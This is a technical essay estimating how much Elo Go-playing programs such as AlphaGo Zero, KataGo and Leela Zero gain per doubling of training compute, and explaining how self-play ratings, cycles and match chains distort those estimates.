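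ELF's curve gives one slope against a fixed opponent, the prototype. The run matched the prototype after roughly 1 million training steps and won 60% of games against it at the end, after 1.5 million. That is a gain of 70 Elo in 0.58 doublings, or 120 Elo per doubling. The checkpoint the team released, from step 1.29 million, was about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype, which would imply more than 400 Elo per doubling. But strength varied a lot between checkpoints, and choosing a strong one overstates the slope.

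The learning rate schedule makes even the lower figure hard to interpret. The team cut the rate tenfold at 500,000 steps and again at 1 million, where the 120-Elo segment begins. From the win rates, they concluded that 250,000 steps at each learning rate would have produced similar strength. That would have halved the compute, so one of the run's doublings added almost no strength. They also tried another 500,000 steps at a still lower rate, but the network hardly improved and its training became unstable.

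Waiting a long time to cut the learning rate adds doublings of training compute to a curve without adding much Elo. Two developers could train equally strong networks with the same method and measure different Elo gains per doubling just because one waited longer to make the cut.

ELF's strength also varied as much from checkpoint to checkpoint after a cut as before it, and the network got worse at ladders after each cut before recovering. ELF also lost strength between 300,000 and 400,000 steps. AlphaGo Zero's curve rose smoothly, possibly because of its test for new networks, which ELF lacked.

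### Why the curves flatten late

Some of the late flattening comes from the linear time axis. Suppose an agent gains a constant 150 Elo per doubling throughout a 40-day run. It gains 150 Elo in the last 20 days and only 23 in the last 4, so its curve looks almost flat at the end even though the gain per doubling hasn't changed.

AlphaGo Zero's slope fell from at least 770 Elo per doubling to about 235 or less. These figures already use a logarithmic scale, so the choice of axis can't fully explain the flattening. The learning rate may be partly responsible. It reached its lowest value after 600,000 steps, about day 8 of the 40-day run, and stayed there for the remaining 2.4 doublings.

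Another reason, Neumann and Gros suggest, is that the networks were too small. When they extended their formula for the best network size from Connect Four and Pentago to DeepMind's budgets, the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were much smaller than the formula recommended. If the formula holds for Go, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs in the same time with networks up to 100 times larger. They cite the long, nearly flat tails of DeepMind's curves as a possible sign of this, since their own best agents for a given budget stopped training well before levelling off.

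The tails are weak evidence that the networks were too small, since they would appear on a linear axis either way. Neumann and Gros are also cautious because Go has a bigger board, many more possible moves and a different way of winning than the games they studied, and because DeepMind used residual convolutional networks while their agents used fully connected ones.

That last difference could reverse the conclusion. Their formula measures size by the number of weights. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per evaluation, but a convolutional layer on a Go board reuses it at all 361 points. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has about 23 million weights, yet one evaluation takes as much computation as it would in a fully connected network with about 8 billion. The formula recommends 100 times as many weights as AlphaGo Zero's network has, or 2.3 billion, and a fully connected network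 of that size would take less computation to run. If computation per evaluation is the right measure of size, AlphaGo Zero's network was already more than three times larger than the formula recommends.

The number of games also makes a factor of 100 hard to believe. A convolutional network that took 100 times as much compute to evaluate would have played only 49,000 games on the 3-day budget. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from its latest 500,000 games, about ten times as many as that whole run would have produced.

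A smaller increase in network size could still have helped. In one experiment, DeepMind trained several networks on the same set of self-play games. Replacing a 12-layer convolutional network with a 39-layer residual one improved play by more than 600 Elo at equal time per move. The networks differed in design as well as depth, so we can't attribute the whole gain to size.

Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search still added about 200 Elo to their final network, and they took this as a sign that the network's capacity limited its strength. But extra search can help any agent that falls short of perfect play, including one whose network is large but undertrained. Separating the two explanations would require training convolutional Go networks of several sizes on the same budget and comparing them at equal time per move.

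## Reading the KataGo and Leela Zero curves

KataGo's main 2019 run has the best-documented learning curve in Go, because Wu published ratings, game counts and GPU counts for each stage. KataGo's network grew three times during training, which strongly affects the curve's slope, whereas DeepMind kept one network size throughout each run.

### The 19-day run

KataGo started with a 6×96 network and trained the next larger size alongside it on the same self-play games. The larger network took over self-play once its average loss caught up with the smaller one's. Sixteen V100 GPUs generated games for the first two days and 24 afterwards, while three or four more trained and tested new networks.

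| Network | Day it finished | Self-play GPU-days | Games (millions) | Elo | Wu's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×96 | 0.75 | 12 | 0.4 | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 10×128 | 1.75 | 28 | 1.0 | −850 | Strong professional |
| 15×192 | 7.5 | 164 | 2.5 | −329 | Superhuman |
| 20×256 | 19 | 440 | 4.2 | +76 | Superhuman |

Zero on this scale is roughly the strength of ELF OpenGo's final network. Every network searched 1,600 positions per move. The labels are rough judgements because no humans played in the rating games.

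The published settings are enough to estimate Wu's other measure of compute, equivalent 20×256 evaluations. KataGo recorded only the quarter of turns that had a full search, so each recorded position took about $600 + 3 \times 100 = 900$ visits in the first two stages and $1{,}000 + 3 \times 200 = 1{,}600$ in the last two. Multiplying these visits by the number of positions recorded in each stage and by each network's compute per evaluation relative to the 20×256 network gives cumulative totals of about 0.9, 4.5, 62 and 223 billion equivalent evaluations.

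| Step | Elo gained | Doublings of GPU time | Elo per doubling | Doublings of evaluations | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×96 to 10×128 | 426 | 1.2 | 350 | 2.4 | 180 |
| 10×128 to 15×192 | 521 | 2.6 | 205 | 3.8 | 140 |
| 15×192 to 20×256 | 405 | 1.4 | 285 | 1.9 | 220 |
| Whole run | 1,352 | 5.2 | 260 | 8.0 | 170 |

Measured from the same games, Elo rose by 260 per doubling of GPU time but only 170 per doubling of evaluations. The figures differ because the small networks left much of each GPU idle. Based on the evaluation count, a GPU did about eight times as much arithmetic per day in the last stage as in the first.

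The reconstructed totals are too high. Wu counted the actual evaluations and reports 2.5 billion after about two days, roughly half the figure above. KataGo stores evaluations and reuses them when a search returns to the same position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports, from personal communication with Wu, that this saves 20% to 50% of the compute. KataGo also searches less once a game is decided. If the totals are too high by about the same factor in every stage, the slope doesn't change. Halving the final total would put the whole run at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

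### What inflates the slope

Comparing networks at equal visits favours the later, larger ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 Elo, or 148 per doubling of visits, to a network similar to KataGo's final one. At that rate, rating all four networks at equal FLOP would remove about half of the 1,352-point gain and leave about 85 Elo per doubling of evaluations. The correction is much smaller at equal GPU time, because the final network probably ran only about three times slower than the first in self-play, and it would leave about 215 Elo per doubling of GPU time.

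The learning rate also fell tenfold at day 17.5, a day and a half before the run ended. That period added only 0.12 doublings of self-play compute but probably produced a good part of the last stage's 405 Elo. Wu gives no separate figure for the cut, but KataGo's next run ended with two cuts that together lowered the learning rate sevenfold, and its 40-block network gained 229 Elo in that period. If the 2019 cut added 200 Elo, the last stage gained about 160 Elo per doubling of GPU time before the cut, not 285. The smaller networks never had such a cut, so their gains in the stage table aren't directly comparable with the last network's.

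The choice of opponents makes about as much difference. Wu's ratings come from games against Leela Zero and ELF. In the KataGo repository's later ratings, based on games against other KataGo networks at 1,200 visits, the same four network files scored −1,146, −476, 327 and 908. The spread is 2,054 Elo rather than 1,352, and each of the three gaps is 43% to 57% wider. The slope for the whole run becomes about 395 Elo per doubling of GPU time, or 257 per doubling of evaluations.

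The training was the same for both sets of ratings. According to the repository, its ratings come mainly from games within a run and may not carry over to other programs, or even to other KataGo networks when the difference is large. Slopes from the two pools therefore shouldn't be mixed.

### A cross-check from the ablations

Wu also trained KataGo for about two days at a time with one improvement removed, a kind of test known as an ablation. For each one, the paper gives the rating after 2.5 billion equivalent evaluations and the factor by which the missing component slowed training. Dividing the Elo lost by the base-2 logarithm of that factor gives another estimate of Elo per doubling:

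$$\text{Elo per doubling} = \frac{\text{Elo lost}}{\log_2(\text{slowdown})}$$

| Component removed | What it does | Elo lost | Slowdown | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | Mixes a few full searches with many fast ones | 87 | 1.37 | 190 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | Gives unlikely moves a fair trial, then drops the failed ones from the training target | 53 | 1.25 | 165 |
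| Global pooling | Lets the network use information from the whole board at once | 176 | 1.60 | 260 |
| Auxiliary policy target | Trains the network to predict the opponent's reply as well | 74 | 1.30 | 195 |
| Ownership and score targets | Trains it to predict who will own each point, and the final score | 190 | 1.65 | 265 |
| Game-specific features | Supplies ladders, liberties and safe territory as inputs | 161 | 1.55 | 255 |

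The six Elo losses total 741, and the six factors together equal 3.2 doublings, for an average of about 230 Elo per doubling. The individual values depend heavily on rounding. If the slowdown from removing forced playouts was 1.20 or 1.30 rather than 1.25, the value of 165 Elo per doubling becomes 200 or 140.

These slopes are higher than the 140 to 180 Elo per doubling of evaluations in the first two steps of the main run, probably because the opponents differ. The ablation ratings come from games among KataGo networks, and in the repository's KataGo-only pool the same two steps gain 285 and 210 Elo per doubling. The ablations therefore agree well with the stage table when both use similar opponents. They can't be used to check for the equal-visit bias, though, because the ablation runs also moved to larger networks during training.

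The ownership target, which trains the network to predict the owner of every point, can save compute without any more games. If a network misjudges one corner, the game's result alone doesn't directly show where it went wrong. The ownership target locates the mistake, so the network should need fewer games to correct it. Playout cap randomization addresses the compromise that a fixed search size forces, since learning to predict results needs many games, while learning to choose moves needs deep searches.

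### Leela Zero's curve

The volunteer-run Leela Zero has a longer training history than KataGo's 2019 run but a much less reliable curve. Wu took roughly every fifth network from the 30th to the 225th (LZ30 to LZ225) and played about 45 games between each pair fewer than 35 versions apart. KataGo and ELF then played these networks, mostly in pairings where the result was hard to predict. The final ratings used about 21,000 games.

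The horizontal axis is the weak part. Some of Leela Zero's training data is no longer online, so Wu had to interpolate its cost.

Bugs slowed learning during the first 10% to 15% of the run. This period takes up most of a logarithmic compute axis, since only the last 2.7 to 3.3 doublings came after it. Every point from this period shows a weaker agent than the same compute would have produced without the bugs.

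Leela Zero later trained on games generated by ELF's networks, which probably sped up its learning, and Wu's estimate leaves out the compute used to generate those games. Leela Zero's networks also grew to 40 blocks, so its late ratings also benefit from comparison at equal visits. All three defects tend to make the curve too steep, either by lowering its start or by raising its end relative to the counted compute. A slope fitted to it would be at best an upper estimate for a clean run.

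Leela Zero's networks are more useful as landmarks of strength. KataGo's first serious run, which lasted 7 days in February 2019, came close to LZ130, which the KataGo repository describes as up to just barely superhuman. The final network of the 19-day run was around LZ200 at equal visits. That network is rated 908 on a scale where the repository's guess for LZ272 is 1,250 to 1,450. Leela Zero's version numbers count networks, not compute, so these landmarks don't give a slope either.

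### Did efficiency change the slope?

Wu estimates that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF and 10 times as efficiently as Leela Zero. These gains shift the learning curve left by 5.6 and 3.3 doublings of compute. At 170 Elo per doubling, a 50-fold gain adds about 950 Elo for the same compute.

The six slowdown factors multiply to about 9.1, which explains 3.2 of the 5.6 doublings of training compute that KataGo saved relative to ELF. Wu suspects that the true product is larger, because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the two-day runs stopped. He attributes some of the remainder to infrastructure and implementation. The ablations also kept KataGo's growing networks, whereas ELF used 20 blocks from the start.

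Global pooling, forced playouts and the auxiliary policy target saved little compute early in training and clearly more later, which steepens the curve. Suppose the compute saving from one technique grows from nothing to a factor of 1.6 over four doublings of training compute. Without the technique, the same gain in strength would take 4.7 doublings, so the slope with it is about 17% steeper.

Growing the network has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Using the final 20×256 network would have taken 24 times as much compute for the first stage's games, but only about 1.6 times as much for the whole run's games. The saving is greatest at the bottom of the curve, which makes the curve flatter. If a 20-block network had reached the same ratings after the same games, the run would have spanned 4.1 doublings of evaluations rather than 8, with a slope of about 330 Elo per doubling rather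 than 170. This is only an illustration, because a larger network would probably have learned more from each early game, but it suggests why AlphaGo Zero, which used one large network throughout, had a much steeper early climb than KataGo.

Leela Zero also grew its networks, so this difference should not affect a comparison with KataGo. KataGo's advantage looks larger early in training than late, which would mean KataGo has the flatter curve. But the bugs in Leela Zero's early training would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence.

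KataGo's second and third runs allow a cleaner comparison, because they used the same four network sizes at first and are rated in the same pool. The second is the 19-day run described above. The third run was 38 Elo behind it after 0.75 days, 196 ahead after 1.75 days, and 185 ahead after 7.5 days, when both runs had reached the end of their 15-block stage. The curves are almost parallel between 1.75 and 7.5 days, so here at least, better training shifted the curve without changing its slope much. A 190-point lead on that part of the curve is equivalent to about 0.6 doublings, or 1.5 times the compute, which matches the repository's estimate that the newer run learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently.

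### The third run

KataGo's third run trained for 157 days between December 2019 and June 2020. It used 28 GPUs for the first 14 days, 36 until day 38 and 46 after that. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives a total of 6,730 V100 GPU-days, 13 times the 19-day run's total of about 510, which counts all of that run's GPUs. The third run passed the 19-day run in strength within 12 to 14 days, so nearly all of its curve is above ELF's level.

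The later part of this run is useful because several networks stayed the same size while compute more than doubled. Comparing a network with its later versions removes the equal-visit bias. The table counts all the GPUs in the run and uses the KataGo repository's ratings.

| Network | Days | Doublings of GPU time | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×256 | 15.5 to 38.5 | 1.5 | 334 | 220 |
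| 40×256 | 47 to 117 | 1.5 | 281 | 180 |
| 30×320 | 47.5 to 117 | 1.5 | 231 | 150 |
| 20×256, extended training | 47.5 to 117 | 1.5 | 183 | 120 |

The 20-block network in the first row generated the games it learned from. By the last row, larger networks were generating the self-play games, and the 20-block network was learning from those. It still improved, but more slowly than the larger networks, which suggests that its size had begun to limit it. The slopes in the 40-block and 30-block rows may be slightly too steep, because those networks could have been catching up by learning from games generated before they took over self-play.

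Extended training also shows that KataGo replaced its small networks with larger ones long before the small ones stopped improving. The third run's 10-block network was rated −280 Elo at the end of its stage and 300 after training on later games. The 15-block network went from 512 to 935. These gains of 580 and 423 Elo took considerable compute, since stronger networks had to generate the games. Neumann and Gros recommend a similarly early switch for Connect Four and Pentago.

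After day 117, the team began experimenting with training on outside data, and the 40-block network gained only 3 Elo by day 145.5. The team then cut the learning rate, and the network gained 229 Elo in the last 11.5 days. A developer who stopped at day 145.5 would have concluded that more training no longer helped. Dividing the late gain by the 0.12 doublings in that period gives a meaningless slope of about 1,900 Elo per doubling. From day 47 to day 157, the network gained 513 Elo in two doublings, or about 255 per doubling, compared with 180 before the experiments and the learning rate cuts.

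### Distributed training since 2020

In November 2020, KataGo's training resumed from the end of the third run as a public project in which volunteers generate the games on their own GPUs. Nobody has published a full compute total for this run, because the hardware varies too much. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives a lower bound for a 40-block network from 2022. That network had 2.9 billion rows of training data (a row is one recorded position), up from 1.23 billion at the end of the third run. If each row took at least as much compute to generate as before, the total was at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days. The assumption seems reasonable, since the distributed run used larger networks and raised its search caps to 1,500 and 250 visits.

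As of 2026, the newest network on the KataGo training site draws on 6.5 billion rows. The same method would put the total at about 36,000 V100 GPU-days, or 2.4 doublings beyond the third run. This bound is less certain than the 2022 one because newer designs may have reduced the compute needed for some rows.

Doubling KataGo's training data now takes years. An older copy of the KataGo site lists 3.0 billion rows from 60 million games in the distributed run, and the current site lists 5.4 billion rows from 106 million games. Volunteers recently added about 24 million rows in a week. At that rate, doubling all the data generated since the start of the third run would take more than five years.

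Much of the recent improvement has come from changing the networks. In January 2023, KataGo introduced an 18-block design that was about as strong as its 60-block networks and faster to run. In March 2026, the project added a 28-block network that an outside contributor, hzy, had trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimizer. In April, it began using an even larger network by hzy for self-play. The July release added support for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The project describes its transformers as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, and self-play began switching to them in late August. In mid-September, the developers suspected that training problems were still limiting the transformers' strength, but the strongest network with a confident rating was already a transformer.

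Some gains needed no training compute. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, lightvector says that release's search improvements were worth about 75 Elo with the same network. KataGo's *Releases* attributes perhaps 15 to 40 more to later search changes. Comparing an old version of the whole program with a new one would include these gains in the apparent return on training.

The site's headline ratings are a poor guide to the slope. They set random play at zero, and a 40-block network with 1.57 billion rows once stood at 13,227, a figure a user quotes in the forum thread where lightvector explains the scale. De Groot (2026) reported a provisional 14,156 for hzy's 28-block network in March 2026, in the forum thread *Article - AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. The difference is 930 Elo for at most about two doublings of data, or over 450 per doubling. This comparison includes gains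 from a larger network, a new design and a new optimizer, all at equal visits, and counts them as gains from data. The scale can also move between the two dates. lightvector points out that new games between very weak networks can shift every rating above them by 50 points without any change in the strong networks.

### The slope far above human level

The fixed-size networks in the third run gained 120 to 220 Elo per doubling, and one later data point is just below that range. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports Wu's estimate that its 2022 network was about 10 Elo stronger than a 40-block version with 6% less data. That is about 105 Elo per doubling, although a 10-point difference is close to the noise in such ratings.

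A reasonable estimate for KataGo far above human level is therefore 100 to 200 Elo per doubling of training compute, measured against other KataGo networks. The gain against outside opponents may be nearer 70 to 130, if KataGo's internal ratings exaggerate gains at that level as much as they did for the four 2019 networks. Nobody has tested this directly on networks that strong. At a fixed network size, the Elo gained per doubling falls as the run goes on, but changes in network size, learning rate and source of games make it hard to say how much of the fall is due to the networks getting stronger. The curves show no sign of the abrupt levelling-off that Hex agents show at perfect play.

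These ratings also imply a very large lead over people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* places the 2022 network at about 4,500 on the Go Ratings scale with 512 playouts per move. That estimate comes from a chain of comparisons, which starts by assuming that ELF with 80,000 visits would win at least 90% of games against the best human. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo had 20 seconds per move in the 2026 handicap match and could consider 26,000 variations in that time. At 148 Elo per doubling of visits, that much search would raise even the 2022 network to about 5,340, almost 1,500 above Shin Jinseo.

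Shin's 2–1 win with two stones suggested a lead of only about 450 to 840 Elo, with a very large margin of error. Human strength has also changed since the AlphaGo matches. The professional Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult. Even so, the chain of program ratings probably overstates KataGo's lead over the best players.

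## When the ratings mislead

Rating errors that grow from one end of a learning curve to the other can make the measured Elo gain per doubling of compute too large or too small. An error that adds the same number of points to every agent does not change the curve's slope.

### Inflation in self-play ratings

A program's rating tends to rise faster in games against its own recent versions than in games against other opponents. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a Go forum thread, chut asked how Leela Zero could have reached 12,000 when AlphaGo Master was below 5,000. Part of the answer is that Leela Zero's scale sets zero at random play. But another member, Uberdude (2018), used test matches against a fixed ELF OpenGo network to show that Leela Zero's rating gains were also too large.

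| Match date (2018) | Leela Zero network | Its self-play rating | ELF's win rate | Elo behind ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 130–131 | 10,730 | 93% | 468 |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 375 |
| 29 July | 157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 |
| 30 July | 159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 |
| 25 August | 172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 |

Between 4 May and 30 July, Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114, but it gained only 232 Elo against ELF. Its own scale overstated the gain by a factor of about 5. This factor is rough because it depends on the end date: it is 4.7 if the period extends to 25 August and 3.6 if it stops at 29 July. Network 159 had a higher rating than network 157 but did worse against ELF.

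Luck in the promotion matches can explain much of the inflation in Leela Zero's ratings. Leela Zero promoted a new network if it won at least 55% of about 400 games against the current one, and used the margin of that win to set the new network's rating. A forum member named jlt calculated that a network exactly as strong as the current one passes about one time in 39, and is then rated at least 35 Elo higher. Unlucky networks don't offset these gains, because they fail the match and are never added to the rating scale.

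Leela Zero's figures fit this explanation well. About 28 promotions separate the networks of 4 May and 30 July, so each one added about 39 Elo on Leela Zero's scale but only 8 against ELF. If every candidate were really 8 Elo stronger than the current network, about 7% would pass a 400-game test, and those would have scored 56% on average, which corresponds to a gain of 42 Elo. Luck alone could therefore inflate the measured gain by a factor of 5.

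Bill Spight, another member, suspected instead that successive versions of Leela Zero share weaknesses that ELF can exploit but that they never exploit in each other. Replaying the promotion matches would help separate the two explanations, because new games would remove the luck but leave the shared weaknesses.

Picking the best of many noisy ratings has the same effect as the promotion test. According to lightvector, KataGo's website guards against lucky ratings by subtracting two standard deviations from each network's rating and choosing the network with the highest result. A user still noticed the top network's rating fall as more rating games came in. A compute frontier also selects the highest ratings, but this steepens the slope only if luck raises ratings more at the top of the curve, for instance because more agents compete there.

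KataGo's self-play ratings seem less inflated than Leela Zero's, since its four 2019 networks gained about 1.5 times as much Elo against other KataGo networks as against outside programs. For chess, a poster in the forum thread *LCZero update* guessed that a Leela Chess Zero network with a self-play rating of 3,100 had a true rating of about 1,050. The two scales have different zero points, so the ratio of those ratings doesn't measure inflation. Measuring it requires playing early and late checkpoints against the same outside programs and comparing the Elo gain with the gain in self-play.

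The number of compute doublings needed to close a rating gap is the gap divided by the Elo gained per doubling. Rating inflation cancels out of this calculation if both figures come from the same pool of players, but not if the gap comes from human games and the gain per doubling comes from self-play. For example, a gap of 1,500 Elo measured in human games takes 10 doublings to close at a true gain of 150 Elo per doubling. If self-play inflates that gain to 225, the same gap appears to take fewer than 7.

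### Cycles

Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a cycle, a player's rating depends on who else is in the pool.

In a mailing-list discussion started by Yamashita (2021), *CGOS source on github*, Brian Lee gives an example in which four programs play rock-paper-scissors. One always plays rock, one always plays paper, and two always play scissors. If every pair plays equally often, an Elo fit puts rock 92 points above scissors and 184 above paper. It therefore predicts that rock will score 74% against paper, although rock loses every one of those games. Rock's rating is too high only because it has two scissors programs to beat.

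Lee describes a remedy from a 2018 DeepMind paper, which is to weight the opponents so that duplicates don't count extra. In this example, rock and paper would each get a weight of one third, and each scissors program one sixth. Similar weighting could improve ratings from a pool full of nearly identical checkpoints from one training run.

Cycles can also make a learning curve rise when the agent isn't improving. Suppose each checkpoint beats the previous one in 60% of games, but the fourth plays exactly like the first. A chain of matches between neighbours adds 70 Elo per step, so the fourth checkpoint is rated 210 points above the first. A direct match between those two would reveal the error.

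Strong Go programs also break Elo's assumptions. Wu describes a complicated corner opening, Mi Yuting's flying dagger, that may come up in as many as 30% of games between particular pairs of programs. Different programs have different blind spots in it, so which side falls into a trap depends on the pairing. If one of two otherwise equal programs lost all of those games, it would score 35% overall, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 108 points.

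Choosing moves more randomly doesn't reliably help, because a program can still strongly prefer the losing line. Wu suggests starting rating games from a large sample of positions about 20 moves into professional games, and playing each position twice, swapping colours for the second game.

Varied openings don't solve the problem of ladders, which some programs read correctly and others don't. With tens of thousands of playouts, the search usually works out a ladder in time, and Wu guesses that the remaining weakness lowers a program's rating by 20 to 50 Elo. With 200 or 800 playouts, an otherwise superhuman program can lose a game to a ladder, so curves measured with little search are more prone to this error. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program CrazyStone, saw it beat a late Leela Zero network twice through very similar ladders, with CrazyStone using only 15 playouts per move. He expects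 such a large blind spot in a strong program to compress the ratings, which can flatten a curve.

Cycles may be less of a problem among strong players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* cites an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, meaning that A's results against B and B's against C better predict A's results against C. If that is right, cycles distort the amateur part of a learning curve more than the superhuman part, though Wu's examples show that they also occur in the superhuman part.

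### Long chains of matches

Rating two agents through a chain of matches can overstate the gap between them. If agent A scores 95% against B and B scores 95% against C, each gap is about 511 Elo, which puts A 1,023 Elo above C. A should then lose only one game in 362 to C. If A actually loses one in 100, perhaps because of a blind spot, the gap calculated from their direct games is only 798 Elo.

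Coulom found a possible example of misleading ratings on CGOS, a server where Go programs play one another. He reconnected CrazyStone with the same network and hardware it had used about three years earlier, and its rating came out about 450 Elo lower. He suggested that this happened because older programs had disappeared from the server. Those programs had beaten GNU Go, a weak traditional program, and lost to the neural-network programs, both by large margins. Without them in between, the neural-network programs' ratings depended directly on games against GNU Go and couldn't rise as high.

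Yamashita, who maintains the server, thought the absence of the program Zen might be the reason. He tried treating the old and new CrazyStone as one player, but the ratings of the other old programs barely changed. Coulom concluded that the Elo model fit this data too poorly for an easy fix.

Yamashita had seen a similar effect in ratings of shogi players. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest of the women professionals he rated, had a rating of 1,578 from all her games but only 1,286 without her games against other women. Games between women and men were rare, so the link between the two groups was weak.

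Random errors also build up along a chain of matches, though slowly. A 400-game match between nearly equal players has a standard error of about 17 Elo, and a chain of 30 such matches has one of about 95. A consistent bias grows faster because it never cancels. An error of 5 Elo in the same direction in each of the 30 matches adds up to 150 Elo.

Rating software can also shrink the rating gap across a chain. A player who wins every game would get an infinite rating, so some methods use a prior, which in effect adds a few imaginary draws to the results. Two draws count as one win and one loss, so if the prior adds two to each match, a result of 18–2, worth 382 Elo, becomes 19–3, worth 321. Over ten such links, a gap of about 3,800 Elo would shrink by about 600. With 1,000 games per link, each link would lose only about 1.5 Elo. A curve will therefore look too flat wherever its checkpoints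 played few games.

Games between agents several links apart in the rating chain test for all of these errors. If the agents' ratings predict a score of 95% and the actual score is 85%, the chain has overstated the gap by about 210 Elo. The agents should be far enough apart to expose the problem but close enough for the weaker one to win some games.

### Checks on the Hex and Connect Four slopes

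Jones worried that cycles might have affected his Hex frontiers, especially because he had trained different numbers of agents for different board sizes. He therefore rated every agent again using only its games against a single top agent, about 64,000 per pairing. The new ratings did not depend on chains of matches or on the other agents in the pool.

If ratings were inflated among closely related agents, the original fit would normally be steeper than the second. The second fit was steeper, at 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute compared with 510 for the original, which is evidence against inflation.

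It was also noisier, because even 64,000 games are too few to rate the weakest agents. Under the Elo formula, a player 2,000 Elo below perfect play would win one game in 100,000, not one in a million as Jones writes. At the 1,860-point gap in his original fit, a random player would win only one or two of the 64,000 games. The difference between 510 and 600 may therefore be partly noise.

Jones's test also can't detect a weakness that all his agents share, because the top agent was trained the same way as the others. His matches against MoHex provide an outside check only at the top of the scale.

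Neumann and Gros dealt with shared weaknesses by building their own outside opponents for Connect Four. They started with a solver that gives each legal move $a$ in position $s$ a score $q(s,a)$. The score is higher for faster wins and lower for faster losses. They then made weaker players by choosing moves at random with probability

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{q(s,b)/T}}$$

At a temperature $T$ near zero, the player almost always makes the best move. As $T$ increases, its choices become more random, until it plays every legal move equally often. Neumann and Gros used a range of temperatures to create opponents at every level their agents had reached. This avoided the ratings of minus infinity that agents got when the perfect solver was their only opponent and they never won.

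When the ratings were recalculated without any games between two trained agents, strength still grew with network size at almost the same rate, so self-play inflation can't account for that trend. The ratings of small agents were slightly more spread out, perhaps because all the opponents used the same underlying strategy. The test covered network size rather than training compute, so it supports the slope of 66 Elo per doubling only indirectly.

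Neither study tested Go. The small-game slopes are therefore better protected against rating errors than the Leela Zero and KataGo slopes.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

An agent can have a very high Elo rating and still lose to an opponent unlike any in its rating pool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained to beat KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but lost to most amateurs. Elo can't rate such a program meaningfully, because its games against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, while its games against amateurs would put it thousands of points lower.

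Attempts to remove the weakness have had limited success. KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training games in December 2022, and later networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then trained a new attacker that won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

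Tseng and colleagues also tested two other defences. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the defender's compute. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which had the same kind of weakness. KataGo began moving to transformers in 2026, but this result gives little reason to expect that change alone to fix the problem. Some defences did make attacks less effective or increase the compute they required.

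These losses don't invalidate the slopes measured in games between ordinary players, who rarely create the positions that the attackers aim for. Elo predicts an agent's results against players like those in its pool, but not against an opponent searching for its weaknesses. A steep rise in Elo with compute is no evidence that more training is removing those weaknesses.

### Checklist for a published curve

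- Look for opponents from outside the training run. If the agent gained much less against them, use that smaller gain for the slope.
- Find out whether the games that selected a checkpoint also count towards its rating. New games remove the luck of selection.
- Compare the predicted and actual scores of agents that are far apart in training, not only of neighbours.
- Check the number of games at the weak end of the curve and how the rating method handles perfect scores.
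- Make sure the games vary. Neumann and Gros kept repeated games to about 5% or less.
- Be more cautious if the agents searched only a few hundred positions per move, since blind spots such as ladders then decide more games.
- Before dividing a rating gap by a slope, check that both come from the same pool.

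## How many doublings cross the human range

AlphaGo Zero took about 3.6 doublings of training compute to go from playing like a human beginner to beating the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Dividing the Elo gap between a beginner and the world number one by KataGo's Elo gain per doubling gives 13 to 20 doublings for roughly the same range. The two estimates differ mainly because the Elo gain per doubling changes during training and because the two programs' developers handled network size differently.

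### Where the count starts

The number of doublings from random play is undefined until someone chooses a starting amount of compute, because halving that amount always adds one doubling.

The AlphaGo Zero paper offers several candidates. Silver and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, and the program generated games in batches of 25,000. If the rates were steady, the choice changes the number of doublings as follows.

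| Start of the count | Doublings until AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee |
|---|---|
| First self-play game | 21.2 |
| First 1,000 training steps | 8.5 |
| First 25,000 games | 6.6 |
| Hour 3, when it played like a beginner | 3.6 |

The first three starting points do not depend on how well the program played. If DeepMind had saved checkpoints ten times as often, the second figure would be 3.3 doublings higher for the same training run.

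KataGo's early history has a similar problem. In *KataGo self-play learning game samples* (2019), the program's author, lightvector, posted games from successive points in training. The earliest sample comes from about 4,000 self-play games, and he judged the network to be around mid-amateur dan at 280,000, which is 6.1 doublings later. His count excludes an initial seed of "some tens of thousands" of almost purely random games. Adding 30,000 seed games to both totals cuts the figure to 3.2. Which figure is better depends on how much compute the seed games took.

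A more useful starting point is the first measurable improvement over random play, such as the first checkpoint to score 76% against a random player, a lead of 200 Elo. Jones's 12 doublings for Hex on the 9×9 board start at such a point, where his fitted line rises above random play. Doing the same in Go would require matches between early checkpoints and a fixed random player.

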